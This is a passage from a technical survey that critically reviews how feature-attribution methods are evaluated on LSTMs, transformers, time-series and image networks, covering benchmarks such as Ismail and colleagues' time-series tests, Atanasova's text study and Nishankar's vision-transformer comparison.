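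The methods do worse on a task that requires detecting certain pairs of letters, such as an a followed at some point by a b. In "aacb", Hao expects both a's and the b to get credit. One of the hand-built networks counts the b's that follow an a. Removing either a leaves this count at one, so occlusion gives both a's zero credit. This is a known problem with evidence that occurs twice. Whether it is an error depends on the definition of relevance, since neither a is needed if the other is there.

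All five methods produced some wrong attributions across the four networks. LRP sometimes gave zero everywhere because intermediate values had been rounded to zero. The gradient methods gave clearly different maps for two networks that solve the letter task equally well, even though these methods in theory depend only on the function a network computes. The two networks give the same output for every string of letters, but they can still differ at the points between letters, which affect the gradients.

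These networks answer the objection about what the model actually used, but they differ from trained ones. Hao saturates the gates with a constant of 50, where the slope of a sigmoid is about $2 \times 10^{-22}$, so almost no gradient passes through. Training seldom produces gates this extreme, so the results probably overstate how poorly gradients explain ordinary LSTMs. The counting mechanism is realistic, since trained LSTMs also learn to count, as with the cell that tracked line length.

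### Known-answer tests on language models in 2026

Small networks may not be representative of large ones, and networks may learn simpler functions on artificial tasks than real tasks require. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) applies the splicing idea to four transformer language models, GPT-J, LLaMA, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5. Each of its 2,000 inputs joins a story passage to a science passage, followed by a question that the science passage answers. The attribution for the first word of the model's answer should fall on the science passage.

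Their score is the attribution on the science text minus the attribution on the story. Integrated gradients scored between −0.28 and −0.41 on the four models, which would mean it gave the story more weight than the relevant science text. Their own method scored between 4.25 and 5.10. But they say the attributions sum to 1 over the whole text, and their method gives no negative attributions, so the difference could not exceed 1. This discrepancy is unexplained, so the sizes of the scores mean little, and the ranking may be unreliable too.

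The answer key is also less reliable than for spliced newsgroup posts. One question asks where in a plant photosynthesis mainly takes place. A large language model may well answer "leaves" from its training, without using either passage. Running the models on the questions alone would show how often this happens.

Xie and Al-Moubayed face a similar difficulty in their test with edited sentences. GPT-2's own response had the expected sign for only 70 per cent of insertions and 77 per cent of deletions. It is unclear what a faithful explanation should look like for the remaining pairs.

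Sarpong and Commey point to a protocol by Bastings and colleagues in which the researcher plants a shortcut in the training data, such as a word that always occurs with one label, and trains a model on it. After confirming that the model uses the shortcut, the researcher tests whether attribution methods rank the planted word near the top. Sarpong and Commey stress that this provides a controlled, known answer about what the model relies on, which human annotations can't. The protocol works for both LSTMs and transformers, but it requires training a new model on altered data. A planted word is also an easy target because it affects the prediction on its own, whereas the effect of a word like "not" depends on the words around it.

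## Multivariate time series: why methods that work on images confuse time steps with features

A hospital record with 30 measurements taken every hour for two days is a grid of 1,440 numbers, each belonging to one measurement and one hour. A doctor who asks why a network predicted a death needs to know which measurements mattered and when. Knowing only that hour 40 mattered doesn't tell the doctor whether the prediction depended on lactate or blood pressure.

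Images and multivariate time series are both grids, but neighbouring pixels resemble each other in both directions, whereas the order of the features in a time series is arbitrary. People can see at a glance when an attribution map misses the dog in a photograph. They can't check a heatmap of laboratory values by eye in the same way, so researchers rely heavily on artificial data in which they have planted the signal.

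### A benchmark with 70 artificial datasets

Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, generated 70 datasets by combining ten designs with seven random processes for the background values. Each series is a grid of 50 features by 50 time steps. In most of the datasets, they chose a block of cells and added 1 to each cell for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. The block stays in the centre in the Middle Box data and changes place from one series to the next in the Moving Box data. In the Rare Time and Rare Feature data, it covers less than 5 per cent of the grid.

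They trained an LSTM, an LSTM with input-cell attention, a transformer and a temporal convolutional network (TCN). Input-cell attention lets each step draw directly on earlier inputs, and a TCN applies one-dimensional convolutions along the time axis. They explained these networks with ten attribution methods, including gradients, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, several kinds of occlusion and sampled Shapley values, but not LRP. The main results cover only networks with an accuracy above 95 per cent.

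To find out which cells a network needed, Ismail and colleagues masked the highest-ranked cells until these accounted for 10 per cent of the total attribution, then 20 per cent, and so on. They replaced each masked value with one drawn from the random process that had generated the background, to avoid giving the network unfamiliar values. This removes much, but not all, of the off-distribution problem. A network trained on complete blocks has never processed a block with some cells replaced, and in processes where each value depends on the last, a newly drawn value breaks that dependence.

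They then compared the masked cells with the planted ones. If $R_c$ is the attribution of cell $c$, $H$ the set of masked cells and $I$ the set of informative cells, the scores are

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_{c\in H\cap I} R_c}{\sum_{c\in H} R_c}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_{c\in H\cap I} R_c}{\sum_{c\in I} R_c}.$$

Suppose four cells have attributions of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and the first and third are informative. If $H$ contains the first two, precision is 0.5 and recall is 0.8. Because recall is weighted by attribution, it would rise to 1 if the third cell had an attribution of zero, even though the method would have missed that cell completely.

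### The right time steps but the wrong features

The choice of network affected precision and recall more than the choice of attribution method, and no method was clearly better than the others. On the LSTM, masking cells in order of attribution reduced accuracy about as much as masking them in random order, for every attribution method. On the TCN, accuracy fell most steeply with gradients and SmoothGrad. But the methods with the steepest falls usually had the lowest precision and recall, so a steep fall did not indicate a good attribution map.

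Ismail and colleagues also scored time steps and features separately. They counted a time step or feature as informative if it contained at least one informative cell. The methods did better on time steps than on features. Within an informative time step, they tended to give high attributions to almost all the features, so recall over features was very high and precision was very low.

As a control, Ismail and colleagues treated the same grids as images and trained a convolutional network with two-dimensional filters on them. Its gradients were largest at the cells that were informative on both axes, whereas the TCN's gradients were large across whole time steps. Ismail and colleagues also rearranged 784-pixel images of handwritten digits into time series. The TCN's maps were readable when each digit was a single feature over 784 steps, but harder to interpret with two features over 392 steps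 or 28 features over 28 steps. They don't recommend turning every time series into an image, because this often lowers accuracy, and they don't identify the mathematical cause of the confusion.

The first layer may be part of the cause. An LSTM first multiplies all the features of a step by a weight matrix, $u_t = Wx_t$, and a TCN does much the same over a few neighbouring steps. The gradient at step $t$ is $W^\top\,\partial f/\partial u_t$, with the same $W$ at every step. If the output is sensitive to step $t$, every feature with sizeable weights in $W$ is likely to get a large gradient, even if it contains only noise. Training does little to push the weights of noise features all the way to zero. A two-dimensional filter responds to local patterns, such as a block of raised values, and has no separate weight for each feature.

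If this explanation is right, the output depends on the noise features, and some maps the benchmark marks as wrong are faithful. It would also explain why the architecture mattered more than the method.

### Early time steps that disappear

The LSTM's gradient map also fades towards the start of the series, because gradients shrink as they pass back through the steps. *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2019) tested this on series of 100 steps with the signal in steps 30 to 70. The LSTM classified 98.6 per cent of the series correctly, so it must have used those steps. Yet the similarity between its gradient map and the signal was 0.000, compared with 0.124 for an LSTM with input-cell attention. Even a perfect map would score well below 1, because the formula compares the map with the absolute values of the whole series,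 including noise. When the signal was in the first 30 steps, the LSTM's accuracy was only 53.4 per cent, close to chance, so that experiment is not a fair test of the map.

Input-cell attention changes what the LSTM receives at each step. Let $X_t$ be the matrix of all inputs up to step $t$. The network computes

$$A_t = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\tanh(W_1X_t^\top)\big), \qquad M_t = A_tX_t,$$

and the gates use $M_t$ in place of $x_t$. Each row of $M_t$ is a weighted average of the inputs so far. The last step can therefore draw on the first input directly, and the gradient has a path back to it that skips the steps between.

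The best evidence that the ordinary LSTM's maps were wrong comes from an experiment with brain scans. People were scanned while they performed a task and then while they rested. Networks trained on the rest period alone could not identify the task, so that period should get little attribution. But more than 70 per cent of the cells in the top tenth of the LSTM's ranking came from the rest period. Removing this tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2 per cent. Removing the tenth that ranked highest in the network with input-cell attention lowered the same LSTM's accuracy by 6 per cent, so the LSTM relied on cells that its own gradients had not ranked highly.

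Ismail and colleagues used only plain gradients and assumed that these were representative of more complex methods such as LRP and DeepLIFT. On spliced newsgroup posts, however, LRP and DeepLIFT did far better than the gradient norm on an LSTM, which contradicts this assumption.

Another remedy changes the training instead of the architecture. In saliency-guided training, which Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, introduced, each training step masks the $k$ input values with the lowest gradients to produce $\tilde X$, and then minimises

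$$\mathcal{L}\big(f(X),y\big) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(X)\,\|\,f(\tilde X)\big).$$

The second term penalises any change in the output when those values are removed, which pushes the gradients of irrelevant cells towards zero. They report higher precision and recall on multivariate time series and less fading in recurrent networks. On a collection of small images, training took about 3.3 times as long (124 passes of 75 seconds each instead of 118 passes of 24 seconds). Like input-cell attention, the procedure produces a new network, so it can't explain an LSTM that is already in use.

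### Temporal saliency rescaling

For trained networks, the 2020 benchmark paper proposes temporal saliency rescaling (TSR), which builds on any existing attribution method. It has four steps:

1. Compute the ordinary attribution map.
2. Set all the features of one time step to zero, compute the map again, and add up the absolute changes over the whole grid. The sum is the step's time relevance. Repeat this for every step.
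3. In each step whose time relevance exceeds a threshold, set one feature at a time to zero and add up the changes in the map in the same way. The sum is the feature relevance.
4. Multiply each cell's feature relevance by the time relevance of its step. Cells in the other steps get zero.

Suppose the function $f = \tfrac12\sum_t (A_t+B_t)^2$ takes readings from two sensors, $A$ and $B$, over three time steps. Its gradient with respect to either sensor's reading at step $t$ is $A_t + B_t$, so plain gradients can't separate the sensors.

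| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of $A$ | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Value of $B$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gradient for $A$ | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Gradient for $B$ | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Time relevance | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| TSR score for $A$ | 0 | 48 | 0 |
| TSR score for $B$ | 0 | 16 | 0 |

With a threshold of 5, only step 2 qualifies. Setting $A_2$ to zero lowers both gradients at that step from 4 to 1, a total change of 6. Setting $B_2$ to zero lowers them from 4 to 3, a total change of 2. Multiplying these changes by 8 gives 48 for $A_2$ and 16 for $B_2$.

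In this example, gradient times input gives the same ratio, 12 to 4, with a single pass. It works because the value of $A_2$ is three times that of $B_2$. In the benchmark, the background noise is often as large as the planted signal, and integrated gradients, which also multiplies by the input, separated the features poorly.

TSR discards the sign of the evidence, and its scores don't sum to the output. It also fails on a linear model if the underlying method is the plain gradient, because masking doesn't change the gradients, so every score is zero.

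The method computes one map per time step, plus one for each feature at every step that scores above the threshold. With 50 time steps and 50 features, that makes 300 maps if a tenth of the steps qualify and 2,550 if all do. A faster version masks each feature over the entire series and needs only 100 maps. But it multiplies one score per feature by one score per step, so it can't show that lactate mattered in the morning and blood pressure in the evening.

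The table shows the areas under the precision and recall curves for the TCN, where higher is better. Deep SHAP is DeepLIFT averaged over several baselines.

| Method | Middle Box: precision | Recall | Moving Box: precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.328 | 0.457 | 0.229 | 0.394 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.300 | 0.451 | 0.247 | 0.395 |
| Deep SHAP | 0.344 | 0.452 | 0.288 | 0.435 |
| TSR with gradients | 0.381 | 0.471 | 0.326 | 0.456 |

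TSR comes first in every column, but the gains are moderate and hard to judge without a score for random maps, because more than 35 per cent of the cells are informative in the standard version of these datasets. TSR also visibly improved the maps of most other methods, but not those of SmoothGrad and Gradient SHAP.

Researchers still use TSR. *An Explainable Neural Radiomic Sequence Model with Spatiotemporal Continuity* (2025) combines it with integrated gradients to explain a model of lung function. *WinTSR* (Islam and Fox, 2024) tested this combination on electricity use, road traffic and hospital deaths, where it ranked between third and fifth of eleven methods. On the simplest model tested, the combination took 176 minutes, while the paper's own method, also called WinTSR, took 1.9 minutes.

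WinTSR measures changes in the prediction instead of changes in a map. It scores each cell by multiplying the effect of masking that cell by the effect of masking its whole time step. WinTSR ranked first on all three datasets, ahead of plain occlusion in second place. But the time-step effect is the same for every feature in a step, so WinTSR ranks the features within a step as occlusion does. The deletion tests that Islam and Fox used also favour methods based on masking.

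### Whether the failure persists

Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, argue that earlier tests on time series underrated integrated gradients. Suppose one cell raises the predicted probability by 0.3, another lowers it by 0.3, and two others raise it by 0.05 each. Removing the first two together leaves the output unchanged, while removing the two weak cells lowers it by 0.1, so an ordinary deletion test prefers the worse ranking. Their alternative, cumulative prediction difference, removes cells one at a time and adds up the absolute changes:

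$$\mathrm{CPD} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \big\|F(x_k)-F(x_{k+1})\big\|_1,$$

where $F$ gives the class probabilities and $x_k$ is the series without its $k$ highest-ranked cells.

On a GRU that predicted hospital deaths, integrated gradients had a CPD score of 0.342 with 50 cells removed. Extrmask, a newer method that learns which cells to mask, scored 0.204, and TimeX++, also designed for time series, scored 0.027. On comprehensiveness, however, Extrmask scored higher than integrated gradients, at 0.234 against 0.001. Jang and colleagues concede that a ranking that alternates between positive and negative cells can inflate CPD.

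TIMING keeps random segments of the series at their real values while the rest moves along the path from zero. This makes the intermediate inputs more like real series but loses completeness. On the hospital data, TIMING scored 0.366, a small gain over integrated gradients. On data from boilers, it scored 1.578 against 0.752. Its settings may need adjusting for other data. *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations* (2026) found that TIMING performed near chance in a forecasting test with the default settings, which made the segments fill the entire 96-step window.

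Given these results, the 2020 verdict that attribution methods fail on multivariate time series looks too broad. On Switch-Feature, an artificial dataset in which the relevant feature changes over time, integrated gradients had a precision of 0.918 on a GRU, though a recall of only 0.433. Precision that high would be impossible if the method highlighted every feature in the relevant steps. But the tests on real data don't rule out that a method finds the right step and the wrong feature, because they measure the total effect of the removed cells, and a method can do fairly well on that by finding the right steps.

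*Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (2026) selects sensors by averaging each sensor's attributions over time. If an attribution method gives all the sensors in an important time step similar scores, their averages will be nearly equal and the selection will be close to arbitrary.

Other recent methods score larger parts of the grid. *GRAIL* (2026) computes a grouped version of Shapley values for regions of a series and replaces removed regions with generated content. It scored higher than twelve other methods on all six groups of data, with rank correlations of 0.66 to 0.92 between a region's score and the effect of removing it. The test probably favors *GRAIL*, because it also replaces removed regions with generated content. *GroupSegment-SHAP* also came first in deletion tests on four datasets, but it avoids part of the problem by giving sensors in the same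 group a shared score.

Explanations can also be good on average but bad in individual cases. In *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026), masking by attribution harmed forecasts much more than random masking on average across 30 series, but the standard deviation between series was about as large as the average difference.

### What critics say about artificial data

The main objection to planted signals is that a network need not use all of them. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) examines how much this matters in simple series with one feature and 150 steps. The researchers added a pulse, wave, trend or change of level to noise, and made this signal either stronger or longer in one class. They then used gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion to explain two convolutional networks.

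In seven of the eight datasets, scores against the planted signal were better for the class with the stronger or longer signal. Scores from a two-sided deletion test were better for the other class in six of the eight. Across datasets and classes, the rank correlation between the two kinds of score ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) had already reported that deletion scores can differ between classes.

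Baer and colleagues advise caution with deletion tests, but the planted answers could equally be the problem. A network can recognise a change of level from its edge alone, and a faithful map would then highlight a few time steps and miss most of the window that counts as correct. Their series have only one feature, so the tests don't disagree because of confusion between features and time steps.

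Some recent benchmarks have a similar weakness. One dataset in *AnchorMoE* (2026) contains a short pattern that defines the class and a weak shift in another channel that also depends on the class. The benchmark counts only the pattern as correct, so a faithful explanation of a network that uses the shift would lose points. *GroupSegment-SHAP* acknowledges a different bias in its tests, where the planted patterns have the same shape as the groups that the method scores.

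Real data with marked answers have the same difficulty. *TimeSAE* (2026) uses heart recordings in which the QRS interval, the sharp spike in each beat, is marked as the correct answer. That choice reflects medical knowledge about arrhythmia, so agreement with it mainly shows that an explanation is plausible.

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that a flat list of scores can't faithfully describe a time-series model as a whole, even if the scores take time into account, because it leaves out how variables influence one another across time steps. The paper proposes a graph of these influences instead, but leaves building a method that meets its conditions to future work.

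## Comparing methods over several architectures and data types at once

A ranking of explanation methods from one network and one dataset may not hold for other networks or datasets. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) tested this in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* by running the same methods on three architectures and three text tasks and scoring them all the same way.

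### Three architectures and three text tasks

One task was to judge whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The other two were to classify the sentiment of film reviews and of tweets. In all three datasets, people had marked the words that justify the correct label. The networks were a convolutional network much like Kim's, a bidirectional LSTM and the transformer BERT. The LSTM did about as well as the convolutional network on sentence pairs and tweets but much worse on film reviews, which average 835 tokens. Its F1 score there, which combines precision and recall, was 0.57, compared with 0.77 for the convolutional network and 0.86 for BERT.

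The methods were occlusion, LIME, sampled Shapley values, plain gradients, gradient times input and guided backpropagation. Each gradient method came in two versions, which reduce a word's embedding scores to one number by taking either their L2 norm or their mean. Atanasova and colleagues used five measures:

- **Faithfulness:** they ran a deletion test with mask tokens and computed the area under the performance curve. Lower is better.
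- **Agreement with people:** they checked how highly each method ranked the words that people had marked.
- **Confidence:** they tried to predict the network's confidence from the gap between the scores for the predicted class and those for the other classes.
- **Consistency across models:** they trained each architecture from several random starting points, added untrained copies, and tested whether pairs of networks with similar activations on a text also had similar explanations.
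- **Consistency across inputs:** they did the same for pairs of texts on one network.

They rescaled each of the five measures to run from 0 to 1 and averaged them. The table gives these averages for most of the methods, and higher is better.

| Network | Task | Gradient, norm | Gradient times input, norm | Gradient times input, mean | Occlusion | Shapley | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
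| Convolutional | Pairs | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.576 | 0.554 | 0.460 | 0.571 | 0.209 |
| Convolutional | Reviews | 0.796 | 0.759 | 0.662 | 0.411 | 0.648 | 0.572 | 0.468 |
| Convolutional | Tweets | 0.631 | 0.636 | 0.613 | 0.594 | 0.630 | 0.681 | 0.384 |
| LSTM | Pairs | 0.800 | 0.820 | 0.432 | 0.609 | 0.606 | 0.759 | 0.166 |
| LSTM | Reviews | 0.583 | 0.685 | 0.481 | 0.589 | 0.605 | 0.233 | 0.343 |
| LSTM | Tweets | 0.704 | 0.693 | 0.441 | 0.681 | 0.526 | 0.630 | 0.225 |
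| BERT | Pairs | 0.781 | 0.796 | 0.364 | 0.523 | 0.479 | 0.809 | 0.201 |
| BERT | Reviews | 0.687 | 0.676 | 0.432 | 0.323 | 0.481 | 0.604 | 0.517 |
| BERT | Tweets | 0.696 | 0.754 | 0.307 | 0.556 | 0.667 | 0.553 | 0.185 |

Atanasova and colleagues conclude that gradient methods are the best for all three architectures and all three tasks. A gradient method has the highest average in seven of the nine rows, and LIME has the highest in the other two. One of the seven is the LSTM on tweets, where guided backpropagation with the norm averages 0.720.

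### Gradients, or scores without a sign?

The conclusion fits the table poorly for gradient times input, which is among the best methods with the norm and among the worst with the mean. The important difference is that the mean can be negative and the norm cannot. Atanasova and colleagues suggest instead that the mean smooths out differences between words, but the mean is the dot product of gradient and embedding divided by a constant, so it ranks words in the same order as the dot product.

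The faithfulness scores divide the same way. The table groups the methods by whether their scores have a sign. The mean of the plain gradient gives almost the same results as the norm, presumably because the software took absolute values before averaging, so it is in the unsigned group.

| Network | Scores | Pairs | Reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Unsigned | 31.6–34.3 | 49.0–49.8 | 35.6–35.9 |
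| Convolutional | Signed | 47.1–56.2 | 59.1–67.0 | 44.9–65.8 |
| LSTM | Unsigned | 38.0–38.3 | 35.9–36.2 | 36.8–37.2 |
| LSTM | Signed | 44.5–54.7 | 43.6–46.0 | 43.7–55.0 |
| BERT | Unsigned | 37.1–38.0 | 49.1–50.2 | 37.0–39.3 |
| BERT | Signed | 48.1–57.0 | 59.0–69.0 | 42.2–57.6 |

Every unsigned method beats every signed one in all nine combinations. But all the unsigned methods are gradient methods, so the study can't separate the advantage of using gradients from that of dropping the sign. Taking the absolute values of the occlusion or LIME scores would have helped to settle this.

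It is also unclear why dropping the sign should help. Deleting by signed score removes the evidence for the correct class first, which should lower performance sooner. Poerner and colleagues found the dot product much better than the norm on LSTMs, and Arras and colleagues found occlusion far better than the squared norm when they deleted words. Atanasova and colleagues used zero as the replacement when computing occlusion but a mask token in the deletion test, which may account for some of the conflict.

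On film reviews, the best scores for the convolutional network and BERT are both 49.0, and a random ranking scores 49.3. The standard deviations are 5.6 and 9.2, so there is no evidence that any method found the words these two networks relied on. The LSTM has lower scores on the same reviews, but it also performed much worse before any masking, so the lower scores don't show that its explanations are better. The study also reports only one random score per task, not one per network.

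### What the average hides

LIME has the best average score for the convolutional network on tweets because it does well on measures such as consistency across models. But its deletion score, 65.8, is the worst of all the methods and worse than random (56.5). A user who chose a method by its average score could therefore choose the least faithful one.

The confidence measure favours methods that satisfy completeness. With Shapley values, for example, the gap between two classes, summed over all the words, is close to the confidence. On the LSTM's sentence pairs, the average prediction error was 0.118 with Shapley values and 0.163 with the gradient norm.

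Atanasova and colleagues write that occlusion was the most consistent method across LSTMs on every task, and suggest that simple perturbation may suit recurrent networks best. Their figures support the claim about occlusion only for film reviews. LIME was slightly ahead of occlusion on sentence pairs (0.700 against 0.697), and plain gradients were well ahead of it on tweets (0.667 against 0.454). The results for consistency across inputs are better evidence for their suggestion about perturbation, because all three perturbation methods beat every gradient method on the LSTM in all three tasks.

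But the consistency measures have problems too. Random scores had a consistency of 0.426 across convolutional networks on film reviews, rather than the expected value of about zero. The measure also compares networks by their activations averaged over layers and units, and networks with similar averages may still compute their outputs differently.

### Thirteen methods on eight image networks

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for images. They used one convolutional network, ResNet-50, and seven vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them somewhat as a language model processes words. The transformers differ mainly in how the patches exchange information. All eight networks classified the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which come with exact outlines of the objects.

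The 13 methods included gradients and their variants, Grad-CAM, occlusion, LIME and two methods designed for transformers. Nishankar and colleagues measured five properties:

- Faithfulness, by comparing attributions with the change in output when they altered groups of pixels.
- Localisation, by checking whether the attribution falls on the object.
- Robustness, by measuring how much the map changes when the image changes slightly.
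- Complexity, by measuring how concentrated the map is.
- Computing time.

The table reports two measures of localisation. In the pointing game, a method scores a hit if its highest pixel lies inside a box around the object. These boxes fill 59 per cent of the average image, so a random pixel scores about 0.6. The stricter measure is the share of the attribution that falls inside the object's exact outline, and a random map scores 0.18 on it. The last two columns give this share, and the others give pointing-game scores. Grad-CAM++ is a version of Grad-CAM that weights the gradient at each position separately instead of averaging the gradients first.

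| Network | How positions exchange information | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Gradient | SmoothGrad | LIME | Grad-CAM, share | VarGrad, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolution | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | Attention over the whole image | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | Attention within windows | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
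| PVT-v2-B2 | Attention to a reduced map | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | Attention within blocks and over a sparse grid | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | Convolution and attention | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | Linear attention | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | Linear attention | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

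(Linear attention is a simplified form of attention whose computing time grows in proportion to the number of patches.)

Grad-CAM ranks at or near the top on ResNet-50 and last on EfficientViT-B2. Its perfect pointing-game scores are misleading, because on Swin-B, MaxViT-S and MobileViT-v2 only 51 to 60 per cent of its attribution lies on the object. VarGrad equals or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks by this stricter measure.

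### How far the rankings transfer

Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods on each network by pointing-game score and compared the rankings. The average rank correlation between two networks was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They conclude that rankings transfer only weakly.

Even rankings from two similar networks are unlikely to match perfectly, so the figure of 0.35 needs a point of comparison. The published scores give a correlation of about 0.67 between EfficientViT-B1 and B2, two sizes of the same design. Many scores are also so close that small differences can change the order of the methods. On ResNet-50, eight of eleven methods score between 0.92 and 0.98.

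Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ are also much of the reason why method rankings fail to transfer between architectures. The correlation between the rankings for ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 is 0.17, but it rises to about 0.87 when these two methods are left out. For EfficientViT-B1 it rises only from about −0.15 to 0.33, because RISE, which averages random masks weighted by the network's output, also changes rank considerably. The warning against carrying a ranking from one architecture to another is therefore sound, but it applies most strongly to methods that rely on the layout of a particular layer.

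The benchmark has only one convolutional network, so it can't show whether two convolutional networks would agree better with each other than with a transformer. The networks also range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, and Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of architecture and size.

Some methods don't run on every architecture. A version of LRP for transformers works only on ViT-B/16 because its software has no rules for the other types of attention. The standard LRP software fails on at least one layer in every transformer family. Attention rollout, which multiplies the attention weights of successive layers, also runs only on ViT-B/16. It was the most stable method there, but its maps were almost flat, and its pointing-game score of 0.64 is barely better than chance.

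### Proposed causes of the failures

Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT even though the model has a final feature map with the same resolution as those of Swin-B and PVT-v2. Nishankar and colleagues attribute the failure to linear attention, which lets every position use information from the whole image and so flattens the map. In 20 images, the relative variation in the map's strength between positions was 0.29 for EfficientViT and 0.56 for Swin-B. The flatter map is a plausible cause, but whole-image access alone can't explain the failure, because every position in ViT-B/16 also has it and Grad-CAM scores 0.93 there.

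Grad-CAM++ fails differently. On ViT-B/16, its average sensitivity to small changes in the image was 17.2, compared with 0.19 on ResNet-50. A few images account for most of this. In a second run on 100 images, the median was 2.0, the mean 18.1 and the highest value 523. Grad-CAM++ computes the weight of position $(i,j)$ in feature map $A$ as

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 Y/\partial A_{ij}^2}{2\,\partial^2 Y/\partial A_{ij}^2 + \sum_{a,b}A_{ab}\,\partial^3 Y/\partial A_{ij}^3},$$

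where $Y$ is the class score. If the two terms in the denominator nearly cancel, the weight becomes huge. Nishankar and colleagues argue that this happens under global attention because the sum then has many terms, whereas attention within windows leaves only a few. In the formula, however, the sum runs over all positions of the feature map whatever the type of attention. Division by nearly zero may well be the cause, but their argument does not establish why global attention should bring it about.

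The implementation also affects the scores. For plain Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16, average sensitivity was 1.94 in the main experiment and 0.27 in the second run, which used different code. This sevenfold difference is larger than many of the differences between methods.

### Why the faithfulness scores were close to zero

To measure faithfulness, Nishankar and colleagues altered 224 pixels at a time, 20 times per image, and correlated the total attribution of those pixels with the change in the output. The average correlations for all methods and networks lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and no method was reliably better than the rest ($p = 0.57$).

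Each altered set covered only 0.4 per cent of the image, so altering it probably changed the output very little. The correlation between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.23, which is close to the reported standard deviation between images of 0.22 to 0.25, so the score for a single image is almost entirely noise.

Nishankar and colleagues took absolute values of all attributions before scoring them, which may also have contributed. If one pixel raises the output and another lowers it by the same amount, altering both leaves the output unchanged, but their absolute attributions add up instead of cancelling. This disadvantages methods such as integrated gradients, whose scores are meant to be summed with their signs. A second faithfulness measure separated the methods somewhat better, but the differences were not quite significant after correction ($p = 0.055$).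 Grad-CAM's score on this measure also varied by architecture, from 0.229 on ResNet-50 to −0.093 on MaxViT-S.

### An LSTM and a transformer on the same texts

Guo and colleagues' evaluation of DeepFaith includes LSTMs and transformers trained on the same film reviews and news articles. The table shows each method's average rank among nine methods over ten faithfulness measures, so lower is better. The table omits DeepFaith because its training used the same measures.

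| Method | Reviews, LSTM | Reviews, transformer | News, LSTM | News, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 3.3 | 5.6 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| Gradient SHAP | 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Occlusion | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| KernelSHAP | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Gradient | 5.2 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| DeepLIFT | 6.1 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| Feature ablation | 6.4 | 5.1 | 6.6 | 8.5 |
| LIME | 7.7 | 6.8 | 4.6 | 4.5 |

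Changing the data changes the ranking of these methods at least as much as changing the network does. The rank correlation between the LSTM and the transformer is about 0.55 on reviews and 0.69 on news. The correlation between reviews and news is about 0.37 for the LSTM and 0.41 for the transformer. These figures are rough because they cover only eight methods, but they don't support choosing a method by architecture alone. On multivariate time series, by contrast, Ismail and colleagues found that the network mattered more than the method.

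Several of the ranks reflect the methods' settings. LIME and KernelSHAP used only ten samples per explanation, too few to determine a separate score for every word of a review, whereas Poerner and colleagues used 3,000 for LIMSSE. On the news transformer, feature ablation ranks 8.5 and occlusion 2.7, although the two should give similar results because ablation removes one feature at a time and occlusion had a window of one word. Perhaps they differ because feature ablation treated each embedding number as a feature, while occlusion treated each word as one.

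DeepLIFT ranks sixth or lower in three of the four columns, although it was among the best methods for LSTMs in the tests by Poerner and colleagues, who had added a rule for the gates. A standard implementation may not include such a rule, so the two evaluations may have tested different versions of DeepLIFT.

### Explanatory inversion in tables, images and text

Tan and colleagues applied SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and occlusion to all three types of data. Besides adding a misleading feature at test time, they proposed a score for how far an explanation is derived from the output instead of from the way the inputs produce it, which they call explanatory inversion. By default, the score is

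$$\mathrm{IS} = \sqrt{\frac{R^2 + (1-F)^2}{2}},$$

and lower is better. $R$ is the average correlation between the change in a feature's attribution and the change in the output when that feature is altered. $F$ is the average change in the output when one feature is removed, with each feature weighted by its attribution.

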